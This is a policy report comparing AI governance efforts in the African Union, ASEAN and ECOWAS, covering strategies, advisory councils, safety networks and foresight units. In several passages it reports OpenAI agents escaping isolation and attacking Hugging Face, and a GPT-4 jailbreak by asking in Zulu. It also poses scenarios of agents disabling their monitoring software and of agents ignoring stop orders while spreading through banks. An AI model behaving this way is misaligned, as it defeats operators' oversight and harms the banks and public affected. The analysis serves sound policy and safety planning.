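A government measures its readiness by scoring itself on 40 criteria, ten under each of four headings: governance structures, human-centred principles, risk and operations management, and relations with outside groups. Each criterion is worth up to three points, and each heading is scored separately out of 30. A score of up to 10 makes a country "emerging", 11 to 20 "promising" and 21 or more "advanced". A country with many AI policies but no way of handling failures could therefore be advanced in governance structures and emerging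 in risk and operations management.

Each country's tasks depend on its tier. Emerging countries should write a national strategy and name an agency to run it. Promising countries should set up a sandbox, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Advanced countries should update their rules as the technology changes.

The method would be useful to a ministry starting from nothing. But the roadmap contains no scores for any member, because ASEAN did not want to rank or compare them, and governments do not have to publish their own. The timetable is also "not meant to be seen as an obligation nor a constraint", and the roadmap does not fix how long the short, medium and long term are for individual projects. Suggested measures of progress for training programmes include enrolment, certificates and job placements, but a country could do well on all of these without getting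 better at noticing dangerous failures.

The roadmap explains why ASEAN works this way. Experts in the region told its drafters that top-down approaches "seldom deliver results in ASEAN" because members differ so much in money, institutions and political priorities. It also acknowledges that governments tend to give responsible AI lower priority than projects that attract investment. ASEAN's plans for 2026 fit that description. In July Kao announced that leaders were preparing a declaration on AI and the growth of small businesses for their November summit.

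### ECOWAS: from a dialogue to a compact

ECOWAS has moved more slowly on AI policy, despite its stronger legal powers. In January 2026 it held a meeting on digital technology in Lagos for officials, experts and others. According to *ECOWAS Holds Thematic Dialogue on Digital Transformation* (ECOWAS, 2026), they agreed that a common regional approach to AI governance and data is important. They also examined whether existing ECOWAS rules suit new technologies.

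Biometric Update's *ECOWAS reflects on common approach to AI adoption, governance* reports that a key decision of the three-day event was to create a single digital market. ECOWAS's digital strategy for 2024 to 2029 already had that aim, so the call for a common approach to AI was the newer result.

The Lagos meeting was one of several consultations on the future of West Africa. ECOWAS planned to combine their recommendations into a "Compact" and put it to heads of state at a special summit. The Compact would cover AI alongside peace, security and trade. It would bind every member if adopted as a supplementary act, but as a political declaration it would have about the same force as the AU's strategy.

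West African lawmakers have proposed a regional pact with a narrower scope, the ethical and "sovereign" use of AI in education. According to Africa Arbitration's *ECOWAS lawmakers push for regional pact on Ethical AI and Digital Education*, the pact would promote responsible AI, produce teaching material in several languages and train teachers through a network of education technology labs. The ECOWAS Parliament mostly advises, so the pact would need the support of ministers or heads of state. Of the three risks described at the start, it mainly addresses dependence, because schools with their own material and trained teachers rely less on a foreign supplier.

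Skills were also the theme of a youth forum in Lomé on 12 May. The Commission's representative in Togo urged governments to give AI and digital skills the same priority as security, roads and energy. According to ECOWAS (2026), the forum was to produce recommendations for the heads of state, including AI lessons from secondary school onwards. ECOWAS was therefore still gathering proposals for its leaders in mid-May. Its accounts of the Lagos and Lomé meetings mention a compact and a set of recommendations, but no draft AI strategy with tasks and dates.

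*Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Niyel announced the six countries' framework on 6 July, on the sidelines of the UN dialogue in Geneva. Niyel led the initiative, not ECOWAS. If ECOWAS later writes its own strategy, it may have to reconcile that strategy with the framework these countries have already accepted.

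### What the texts contain on long-term risk

A side-by-side comparison shows how little of this material deals with rare or distant dangers.

| | African Union | ASEAN | ECOWAS (to May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Environmental damage, bias, privacy, job losses, disinformation, loss of sovereignty and culture, cyberattacks, military escalation | Six present risks of generative AI, plus frontier and systemic risks | General risks of new technology; wider inequality |
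| Frontier or catastrophic risk | One mention of existential risk; proposals for research and for review of large-scale systems | One page, marked for future consideration | None in its accounts of the two meetings |
| Who is to act | Commission, member states, companies, donors | Digital ministers, officials and a working group; companies voluntarily | Commission to draft, heads of state to decide |
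| Deadlines | Two phases to 2030; few dates for single actions | Indicative timetable to 2030 | None announced |
| Monitoring | Readiness index, dashboard, review in 2027 | Self-assessment without ranking; periodic review of the texts | None announced |

The African Union refers to catastrophe most directly in its AI strategy, which recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy does not explain what those risks are or what position African delegates should take on them.

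The strategy also calls for African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, supported by fellowships and research chairs. It proposes an ethics board to review applications from groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. The board is the closest the strategy comes to a control on frontier AI, but frontier developers work outside Africa and would not have to apply.

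The strategy is more concrete about war. It describes how an AI system might wrongly predict a conflict and lead one side to raise its readiness. The other side would see this and do the same, which would seem to confirm the prediction. The strategy also warns about generative AI in critical infrastructure.

The strategy's list of main risks and its safety chapter do not mention biological weapons or AI systems that act outside their operators' control. The second omission is odd because an AU body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, had already raised the issue. In a 2021 resolution, the Commission called on states to maintain human control over AI and wanted this codified as a human rights principle. The strategy describes the resolution in its background chapter but does not address it in the safety chapter.

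The strategy deals much better with gradual dependence on foreign suppliers. This is the long-term risk it gives the most attention, and the one African governments can do most about. It warns that technology from outside Africa could undermine national sovereignty, and it argues that AI on the continent should rely mainly on African investment. Its proposed actions include procurement standards, local-language data and shared computing.

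ASEAN's description of catastrophic risk is closer to that of AI researchers. One page of the expanded guide, headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", covers malicious users who get AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, AI that people cannot control, and self-improving agents that pursue goals harmful to humans. The page mainly recommends further study. On loss of control, it reports a broad consensus that "current technology does not have the capability to pose such risks".

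That judgement dates from January 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face. The incident weakens the case for leaving the subject until later, though it does not prove the guide wrong, because the passage concerned AI fully independent of human constraint and people did stop these agents. The guide also places agents that work without human oversight "in the longer term", but by 2026 companies were already selling agents that need little supervision.

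The frontier page has almost no effect on the recommendations that follow it. Under security, the expanded guide advises ASEAN to consider frontier risks when it writes guidance for companies, and gives phishing messages and code written by AI as examples. Under safety research, ASEAN's role is to bring researchers together and help national AI safety institutes avoid duplicating work. These are useful tasks, but the recommendations don't give governments a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, or a level of risk at which they should keep a system out of a hospital or power grid.

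ASEAN officials sometimes go further in speeches. Kao told the Shanghai conference of a consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, this would require limits on the most capable models, but none of the three ASEAN texts sets any.

The AU strategy and ASEAN's expanded guide also lack emergency plans. Suppose an AI agent begins to spread through banks in several countries on a Sunday night. Neither document establishes who would call whom, which systems to disconnect first, or who could ask the foreign developer for help. A regional organisation could settle these matters without new legal powers or agreement on how likely such an event is.

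### How many states have a strategy or law

The annex to the AU's strategy lists six members with stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya, South Africa and Uganda had dealt with AI alongside other new technologies. Since then, Kenya, Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire have adopted separate strategies, and Nigeria has published one. That makes at least ten of 55 members. The figure for late 2026 is probably higher, as several other governments have been drafting strategies.

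| Organisation | Members with a published national AI strategy (minimum) | Of these, published before the regional text |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | 10 of 55 | 6 |
| ECOWAS | 4 of 12 (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, Senegal) | No regional strategy to compare |
| ASEAN | 6 of 11 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam) | 6 |

AI laws are much rarer than AI strategies. Vietnam passed Southeast Asia's first dedicated AI law in December 2025, while African governments have mostly written strategies and policies.

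Many national strategies came first, so member states cannot simply have copied the regional texts. All six ASEAN countries in the table had a national strategy or roadmap before the 2024 guide existed. In Africa, four of the ten came after the AU's text, but that does not show they were based on it. Nigeria published its draft in August 2024, only weeks after the AU adopted its strategy, and Nigerian experts had begun the work that spring. Kenya's strategy is more likely to have drawn on the AU's. It covers the same years, 2025 to 2030, and refers to the AU strategy, although the drafters may have included the reference only to appear aligned.

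Influence also ran from one member, Singapore, to the region. The 2024 ASEAN guide names Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework as an earlier example and has the same four main components: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. The nine headings of the expanded guide match those of the framework for generative AI that Singapore published in May 2024. Other members get well-tested material for free, but a state such as Laos would largely be following Singapore's approach if it followed the ASEAN guide.

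In Africa, the influence of regional organisations is hard to separate from that of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and the agency has since offered governments one method for assessing their readiness for AI and another for assessing the effects of AI projects. It also gave the AU technical support with the continental strategy, which recommends UNESCO's tools. The idea for an ethical impact assessment in a national strategy may therefore have come through the AU or directly from UNESCO.

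Representatives of 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries produced the Santiago Declaration in 2023 without a treaty organisation in the lead, and before either the AU or ASEAN had endorsed its main AI text. The declaration also drew on UNESCO's recommendation and aimed at cooperation on AI governance and regulation, as the African Union notes in its survey of other regions. UNESCO's Caribbean office had already published an AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021. Governments can evidently agree on general principles through a conference and a UN agency, so a regional organisation has to offer something more, such as following up afterwards.

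### Vietnam and Benin

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk and sets stricter duties for higher levels. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements. Companies must label certain AI-generated content and notify the authorities of serious incidents.

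ASEAN's texts leave out or make voluntary three central features of the EU's AI Act: risk levels with legal duties attached, conformity assessments and compulsory incident reports. The 2024 guide recommends matching safeguards to risk, but leaves companies to assess the risk and choose the safeguards. On incidents, the expanded guide proposes only "a common understanding" of what reporting involves.

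Vietnam's law would probably look much the same if ASEAN's guide had never existed. Vietnam would still have had its 2021 national strategy, a government keen to build a digital industry, and the European law to study. ASEAN may have helped in ways that the law's text doesn't show, for example by giving Vietnamese officials years of meetings with Singaporean colleagues who had already faced the same problems.

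Vietnam now has the national part of the incident-reporting system imagined earlier, but no ASEAN rule requires its officials to pass warnings on to other members.

Benin adopted its strategy on AI and big data in 2023, the year before the AU adopted its own. According to the African Union, Benin's strategy focuses on national data infrastructure, the promotion of AI solutions, training, research and a governance framework. Nearly all of this reappears in the continental strategy, but the overlap does not show that Benin followed the AU, because the AU's annex lists Benin's strategy among the existing ones.

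Benin was ahead of the AU on AI strategy, but as of July 2024 it was among the states that had signed the AU's data treaty, the Malabo Convention, without ratifying it. A government can use a strategy to choose its own priorities and present them to investors, but a treaty may bring questions about whether it has met its obligations.

Benin's strategy runs until 2027, the year of the AU's midterm review, and its successor will be a fairer test of regional influence. If the new strategy includes a public register of AI systems or research on long-term risks, the AU could reasonably claim some credit, since these are not obvious choices for a country mainly interested in growth. More training programmes and data centres would be little evidence of its influence, because Benin chose those without the AU's help.

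### Architecture without governance?

Critics argue that these governance structures have no substance. *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance* (Whitehead, 2026), an opinion piece on iAfrica.com, is subtitled "Africa's AI Momentum Is Real. The Governance Beneath It Is Not." Much of the evidence above supports this criticism. The AU's strategy has few targets, ASEAN's roadmap has a non-binding timetable, and the strongest AI law in Southeast Asia owes more to the EU than to ASEAN.

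Defenders can reply that shared vocabulary makes later rules easier to write. Before officials could argue about a deadline in the incident-reporting rule, they would need to agree on what an AI system is, what counts as an incident, and which company is responsible when one firm builds a model and another installs it. ASEAN has done some of this work. Its guide defines an AI system, a developer, a deployer and a user. For the meaning of "incident", ASEAN points to the OECD's definitions, and it suggests that the duty to report should depend on how severe an incident is. Negotiators of a protocol to the Digital Economy Framework Agreement could start from there. This would help most in countries with few specialist lawyers, whose delegates would otherwise have to work from drafts written by larger neighbours.

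The argument is weaker for the AU. Its strategy defines AI as computer systems that simulate the processes of human intelligence, and lists many abilities, including being creative. That definition is adequate for a strategy but would be hard to apply in law, because a judge would have trouble deciding whether a system such as a bank's fraud filter was creative. ASEAN's expanded guide, by contrast, states that generative AI systems "are not creative, self-aware, or intelligent". The two regions would have to agree on a definition of AI before they could agree to exchange incident reports.

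ASEAN's vocabulary becomes less useful as members pass AI laws that use different terms, because each one makes a regional rule harder to agree on. Vietnam has already put its own definitions into law, and changing them would take another vote in the National Assembly. The vocabulary will therefore be most useful in the next few years, while most members have strategies but no AI law.

The regional texts share hardly any vocabulary for the gravest risks. None defines a dangerous capability, or how far an AI agent must exceed its instructions before its operator has lost control. Officials drafting a rule on either subject would have to start from the work of foreign safety institutes and developers, much as they would have before 2024.

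## Advisory councils and safety networks

Governments in both regions have created or promised expert bodies that could fill the gaps in their AI texts: a safety network in Southeast Asia, and in Africa a council, a panel, an advisory group and several boards.

### What an expert body needs

Suppose one of these bodies hears that an AI agent used by banks across the region can switch off the software that monitors it. The body would need five things to get anyone to act.

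An advisory council needs a mandate that covers AI risks, because a council appointed to speed up the use of AI may regard a warning about them as outside its remit. Its members must be independent enough to deliver bad news, which is hard for a minister who has just signed a contract with an AI supplier and harder for the supplier's employee. The council also needs staff to read technical reports and contact affected organisations such as banks between meetings, since its members usually have other jobs and meet only a few times a year.

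Access to information is harder to arrange. The company that built the agent holds most of the evidence, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. A regional body with no right to ask for records has to rely on published material and goodwill.

Finally, someone in power must be required to respond to the experts' advice. A strict example is Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, under which the government must respond every year to an independent committee's progress report. Ministers can reject the advice, but they have to do so in public. Without such a duty, a ministry can shelve a report without responding to it.

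### ASEAN AI Safe

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) began as a Malaysian project. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that hosted the work. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, made the network one of its priority economic projects. In August, Kao expected an initial rollout by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025).

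Leaders adopted the declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Ministers still had to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary written for civil society groups. Two days after the summit, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025).

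By December, the plan included a governing council of senior officials from ASEAN governments to set the network's direction and a dedicated secretariat to run it, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). The headquarters would open in early 2026, once the digital ministers had endorsed Malaysia's proposal at their January meeting in Hanoi.

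It is unclear whether the ministers approved the proposal. After the meeting, Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the declaration, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). But leaders had already adopted the declaration in October. In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2026), the ministers affirm a commitment to "operationalise the Network" but mention no proposal, governing council, budget or opening date. A later paragraph, on work with the World Bank, describes the network as "newly established". The ministers may have approved details that they did not publish.

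The secretariat did not open in early 2026, and in July Kao still spoke of its opening as a future event. As of early December, neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced that it has opened, who runs it or what it will cost. ASEAN AI Safe has a leaders' declaration and a host city, but there is no public evidence that it is operating. Kao's deadline is a few weeks away. If ASEAN misses it, the digital ministers could take the matter up when they meet in Bandar Seri Begawan in January 2027.

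The yearly change of chair may explain part of the delay. Malaysia handed over to the Philippines in 2026, just as the network needed money and staff, and the Philippine chair's main AI project was the declaration on small businesses. Singapore, which chairs next, aims to widen the use of AI and ease the flow of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Malaysia has kept up its interest in safeguards, and in Manila in November it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on them (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*).

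### A voluntary network and a working group

ASEAN AI Safe will be voluntary and non-binding. Its functions, according to CADE, include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. In the banking example, the secretariat could write to all eleven governments about the faulty agent and offer to train their regulators, but it could not require a bank to hand over its records or a ministry to suspend the product.

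The network will also sit beneath an existing body, the Working Group on AI Governance, which supports the senior digital officials who coordinate AI policy across ASEAN. The working group runs training and is the contact point for foreign governments and industry. MyDIGITAL describes the network as a mechanism to support both the working group and the senior officials. Both bodies are responsible for training and outside partnerships, and the ministers asked only for "alignment and complementarity" in their statement. One sensible division could be for the working group to negotiate policy and the network to supply the technical evidence.

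This arrangement could slow a warning. If the secretariat found the fault in March, its note might pass through the working group and then the senior officials before it reached ministers, whose regular meeting is in January. A secretariat with good contacts would telephone the national regulators directly, and the network's rules should explicitly allow this.

ASEAN already has a faster channel for computer attacks, a regional computer emergency response team that links the national teams handling them. According to ASEAN, all member states and the ASEAN Secretariat have been on its information-sharing platform since May 2025. Malaysia coordinates that project too. The response team had an advantage because national teams already existed and had something specific to exchange, whereas most ASEAN members have no AI safety institute to connect. Until they do, the network could send some of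 its warnings over the existing platform. A warning about an AI agent breaking into a bank would fit there, since that is a cyber threat whoever or whatever directs the agent, but a warning about an agent freezing payments by mistake would fit less well.

### The Africa AI Council

The Africa AI Council, Africa's best-known expert body on AI, is not part of the African Union. It was started by Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments with companies and other organisations as partners. Smart Africa announced the council in Rabat in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members in Kigali that April, according to CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council launches to drive continent's AI innovation* (2025). The Kigali summit produced a declaration that 49 African countries endorsed. The council was announced again there, along with an Africa AI Fund, according to The Point's *Understanding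 Africa’s AI Governance Landscape!* (2026).

Nominations for the Africa AI Council stayed open until 12 September, according to a call published by iAfrica (2025), and Smart Africa named the 15 members in November. The African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped choose them. Seven are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release published by allAfrica, classes the other eight as independent.

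For these council members, "independent" means only that they are not ministers. One is Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa, and another is Microsoft's head of government affairs for the continent. Two more run the AI company InstaDeep and the African and Middle Eastern business of Orange, a telecoms group. The other four come from the Gates Foundation, a project on African languages, the University of Pretoria and a Tunisian technology publication. The four executives know the industry well, and those from Google and Microsoft could put a regulator's question to the right engineer. But if the council were asked whether African governments depend too much on foreign cloud services, it would include two people whose employers sell those services.

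The council first met by video in January 2026 to discuss a roadmap, a calendar of meetings and whether to create technical working groups, according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Appointed Member of the African Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026). Members then met in person in Barcelona, alongside a mobile phone industry trade fair. The council has produced little so far. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, reports progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships but names no published document.

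Its mandate is to recommend ways to make AI accessible, responsible and useful to Africans. Members work on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not a separate theme, though it could fit under governance.

Six months before the council had members, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposed a way to fill the gap. The council would first convene a temporary working group of African safety experts to draft a common position and represent the region abroad. It would then recommend a permanent task force to check whether AI models used in Africa meet safety standards and to connect national safety units as governments set them up.

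Their best argument is that users can more easily get around a model's safeguards in languages with little training data. They write that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well refuse, but finding out requires testing them in Zulu, Hausa and Amharic. African experts are better placed to do that than a team in London or San Francisco.

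Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Wiaterek and colleagues also object to Africa's exclusion from the network, which slightly overstates the problem. Still, one seat is very little for a continent, and Kenya has no duty to report back to its neighbours.

### The African Union's panel on emerging technologies

The African Union has had its own technology advisers since December 2016, when Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then head of the AU Commission, appointed ten experts to the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. Its chair is Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar. Nearly all the members work at universities or research institutes, which makes the panel the most independent of the African bodies. It also has a small secretariat. The *AI Roadmap for Africa*, published in February 2025 by the AU's development agency,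 AUDA-NEPAD, lists three agency officials and one from the Commission in its acknowledgements.

The roadmap, the panel's main recent work on AI, is meant to turn the AU's Continental AI Strategy into steps for training, computing, regulation and investment. It appeared seven months after ministers adopted the strategy, so it could not shape the strategy itself. Few of the panel's members specialise in AI (their fields include medical research, energy and genetic engineering), so the panel drew on more than two dozen outside researchers for the roadmap.

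The panel's task is to find ways for new technologies to help Africa's economy. Its founding instructions also cover guidance on regulation and ethics, so its work could include safety. But under the roadmap's summary, most questions of risk would go to another body, an "AI Governance Advisory Council", which the AU would have to create. The AU has no published duty to respond to the panel's advice, and the panel has no right to demand information from companies.

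### The Peace and Security Council and its advisory group

The AU's Peace and Security Council, a standing body of 15 states that deals with conflicts, has gone further than any other AU body in seeking expert advice on AI. At its first meeting on AI, on 13 June 2024, it requested an advisory group to propose options for governing the technology, including its military uses, and to report every six months. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2024) also asked the AU Commission for a comprehensive study "as soon as possible" and for a common African position on AI.

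The African Union Commission set up its advisory group on AI in March 2025. The group has nine members, who serve four-year terms, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* lists regional representatives, AU departments and partners from the UN and think tanks among the members, and says the Peace and Security Council's secretariat supports the group. The chair, Samson Itodo, heads the Nigerian civic organisation Yiaga Africa and had addressed the meeting that requested the group. Including AU departments makes the group less independent, since their staff would be judging their own employer's work, but it may help the advice reach the officials who need it.

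Ministers on the African Union Peace and Security Council returned to AI in March 2025, calling for an African charter on AI and suggesting an "AU Watch Center" to follow developments worldwide and keep member states informed, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa. The advisory group met in Nairobi that December to plan its work. In a communiqué of 9 March 2026, the council asked the group to make sure that the common position dealt with issues affecting women.

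On 16 April 2026 Itodo briefed ministers in person. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) from that meeting notes progress on a policy brief and asks the Commission to speed up the study and the common position, both of which the Council had requested 22 months earlier. It also asks the Commission and the group to keep monitoring AI and to submit "periodic reports" on emerging risks, but does not repeat the six-month interval.

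The April communiqué does not mention loss of human control over AI systems, and neither do those of June 2024 and March 2026. Ministers endorsed "meaningful human control" in a paragraph on rules that should follow international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. In debates about weapons, the phrase generally means that a person understands and decides on the use of force. It would apply to a drone that picks its own targets, but it doesn't cover how a government should respond to an AI agent that spreads through civilian computers after its operators have ordered it to stop. The April meeting took place three months before the clearest example of loss of control, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The advisory group could cover loss of control in its next report, because its remit of "emerging risks" is broad enough.

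Autonomous weapons get slightly more attention, though mostly not by name. In 2024 the Council asked for frameworks to oversee AI in military operations and a common position on how humanitarian law applies to AI in war. In April 2026 it expressed concern about the "potential weaponization of AI". Neither communiqué contains the phrase "autonomous weapons", but the head of the AU Commission had used it in a March 2025 statement listing threats that AI could make worse (African Union, 2025).

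Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcome the April meeting as the start of a more sober approach. They urge the Council to examine autonomous weapons and algorithms that select targets more closely, because drones are already a favoured weapon in several African conflicts. Drone use may also explain the ministers' caution, since a government that has bought armed drones may not want a regional body to examine how it uses them.

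### Bodies that exist only on paper

In its AI strategy, the AU promised to appoint an advisory board by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that it has appointed that board or the proposed ethics board. The AU could count the Peace and Security Council's group towards its promise, but that group covers peace, security and governance, while the strategy also covers farming, schools and hospitals.

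Other proposals have piled up since. As far as public records show, none of these bodies has members or staff.

| Proposed body | Source of the proposal | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisory board | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Advise the AU on AI |
| AI ethics board | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Review applications to build large AI systems |
| AI Governance Advisory Council | AUDA-NEPAD roadmap, 2025 | Advise on ethics, risk and regulation |
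| AU Watch Center | Peace and Security Council, March 2025 | Monitor AI and inform member states |
| African Centre of Excellence on AI | Peace and Security Council, April 2026 | Research, technical expertise and training |
| Network of national AI centres | Peace and Security Council, April 2026 | Help Africa speak with one voice on AI |

Ministers only told the Commission to "explore" the centre of excellence, and they only encouraged the network. Heads of state have also named Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, African Union Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. A champion can raise a subject with other leaders, but the role is political and does not supply technical analysis.

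Dersso and Habu warn that so many initiatives could fragment AU policy, and call for one framework across the organisation. The list supports their warning, since at least three of the proposed bodies would advise on AI governance and a fourth would track developments that the Peace and Security Council has already asked its advisory group to monitor. The AU would lose little by cancelling most of these bodies and giving their staff to one that already meets.

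### The powers that are missing

The bodies that meet, and the one ASEAN has planned, have different strengths.

| | ASEAN AI Safe (planned) | Africa AI Council | AU technologies panel | AU advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | AI safety: cooperation, research, training | Accessible and responsible AI | New technology for economic growth | AI in peace, security and governance |
| Independent members | No: officials would govern it | Partly: ministers and company staff hold 11 of 15 seats | Mostly: academics and researchers | Partly: includes AU departments |
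| Staff | Secretariat promised | Smart Africa and partners | Small shared secretariat | Peace and Security Council's secretariat |
| Right to information | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| Decision-maker obliged to respond | No | No | No | No, but the Council has asked for reports |

ASEAN AI Safe has the most suitable mandate but has produced the least so far. The AU's advisory group has the best access to people in power, as Itodo's appearance before ministers showed. None of the four has a right to information, and no decision-maker is required to reply to them.

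Governments could supply both without a treaty by requiring, in their contracts for AI systems, that suppliers report serious failures and allow the ministry to pass the reports to the regional body. This would cover only the systems that governments buy. A large supplier might refuse such a clause from a small country, but it would find it harder to refuse twelve ECOWAS members using the same one.

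A duty to respond would be simpler still. ASEAN's digital ministers could promise in the network's terms of reference to answer each formal warning within 60 days and publish the answer. The Peace and Security Council could put the advisory group's report on its agenda every six months, the interval it chose in 2024. Ministers may resist, because a published warning makes later inaction embarrassing.

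### Borrowing experts from national institutes

Critics worry that such bodies add titles without adding capacity. The field is small, so the same people often serve on several of them. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria sits on the Africa AI Council and was one of the researchers for the AU panel's roadmap. Chinasa Okolo was also a researcher for the roadmap, and she co-wrote both the proposal for an African safety task force and the November 2026 mapping of the continent's AI rules. Their work may improve each body they join, but a new council that recruits from the same small group does not increase the number of people on the continent who can test a model.

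Defenders of networks reply that a regional body needs few experts of its own if it can borrow them. Singapore's AI safety institute, at Nanyang Technological University, has worked with foreign counterparts to test models in several languages. It could lend two specialists to the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur for a year. They would know which published tests were reliable and whom to consult in London or Tokyo, and they could turn a technical finding into two pages of advice for a bank regulator in Vientiane. Japan and Australia have also offered ASEAN help with AI safety.

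This is the better argument, at least for Southeast Asia. The secretariat could start with a handful of people, since they would interpret other institutes' tests rather than run their own. The arrangement also suits a voluntary organisation, because governments can accept advice without giving up any authority.

Borrowing specialists has drawbacks. They go home after a year or two and take their contacts with them. Singapore would also choose whom to send and what they worked on, and its approach already shapes ASEAN's guides. Its institute may hold some test results under confidentiality agreements with developers that could stop its staff from sharing them with ten other governments. Malaysia could reduce these problems by hiring a few permanent staff to work beside the visitors and by taking visitors from more than one country.

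The idea would be harder to carry out in Africa, where few national bodies test frontier models. Several national centres could send people, including the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, whose director briefed ministers in April, but they mainly develop and apply AI. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on research groups instead, including the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. These groups could lend researchers sooner than most governments could hire them. The researchers would need to be paid for their time and to work for an organisation that could get their findings to ministers. The AU's advisory group already has that access, so a small technical team attached to it would probably achieve more than another council.

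## Foresight units and early-warning systems

An advisory council that meets a few times a year can discuss only the dangers that someone brings to it. A foresight unit is a standing team, often of only a few people, that works between those meetings. It scans for emerging developments, builds scenarios and brings the results to decision-makers.

Foresight teams now prepare governments for several possible futures without trying to predict which one will arrive. EIPA's *Navigating Strategic Foresight in public administrations*, a guide from a European training institute for officials, explains that early futurologists gave the field a reputation for accuracy with some successful forecasts, but then failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union.

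### From a weak signal to a summit decision

If ASEAN had a foresight unit in Jakarta, its analysts might worry about the payment systems that Southeast Asian governments are connecting. A Thai visitor to Penang can now buy lunch by scanning a QR code with a Thai banking app. In *Foresight in Motion*, Rushdi Abdul Rahim (2026) counts these QR links among the achievements of Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair.

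The work begins with **horizon scanning**, which means reading widely and regularly for early signs of change. In 2026 the analysts would have noted the coordinated attack by AI agents on Hugging Face and the British finding that agents are becoming harder to monitor. They might also have learned from central banks and suppliers that banks in several countries were buying agents from the same company.

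**Sorting** comes next, because a scan finds hundreds of developments and most turn out not to matter. The analysts ask how much harm each one could do, how uncertain it is and how soon governments would have to act. They might discard a one-day outage at a single bank. They would keep the coordinating agents and the connected payment systems, and assess them together because the combination is more dangerous than either alone.

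The analysts then **build scenarios**, short accounts of how events could unfold. In one, transfers start to fail at two Malaysian banks on a Friday evening in 2030, before a long holiday. Within three hours, transfers also fail in Thailand and the Philippines. AI agents have broken in and are altering payment instructions. The agents share what works, so a repair that succeeds in Manila fails in Bangkok an hour later. Shops stop accepting QR codes. Nobody knows whether criminals or a foreign government sent the agents, or whether a company has lost control of them. The unit would also write a milder version, confined to one country, and one with no attack, so that leaders can see what their precautions would cost if they proved unnecessary.

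**Testing** means running existing arrangements through each scenario, ideally in an exercise with the officials who would be on duty. ASEAN's computer emergency teams could share details of the attack immediately, but they could not order a bank to disconnect. The political-security plan adopted in May 2025 lets leaders or ministers meet by video in urgent situations affecting regional peace and stability (ASEAN, 2025), but they may disagree about whether a payments failure of unknown origin qualifies. The disaster system may also apply, since leaders meeting in Cebu included "cascading systemic disruptions" among the hazards it should anticipate (ASEAN, 2026), but many of its tools are for moving relief goods and workers across borders. The exercise would probably show that no one has authority to act for the region in the first few hours.

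Finally, the unit **briefs decision-makers**. It gives presidents and prime ministers a two-page summary and a list of decisions to make, because they will not read a hundred-page report on AI agents.

| Decision for the summit | A possible answer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cut payment links between countries? | Any central bank may cut its own links at once and explain afterwards | Hasty cuts strand travellers and migrant workers |
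| What must central banks tell one another? | Report any suspected AI attack within an hour | A leak could start a run on a bank |
| Who contacts the AI developer and cloud companies? | One government speaks for all eleven | The others must trust it with details of their banks |
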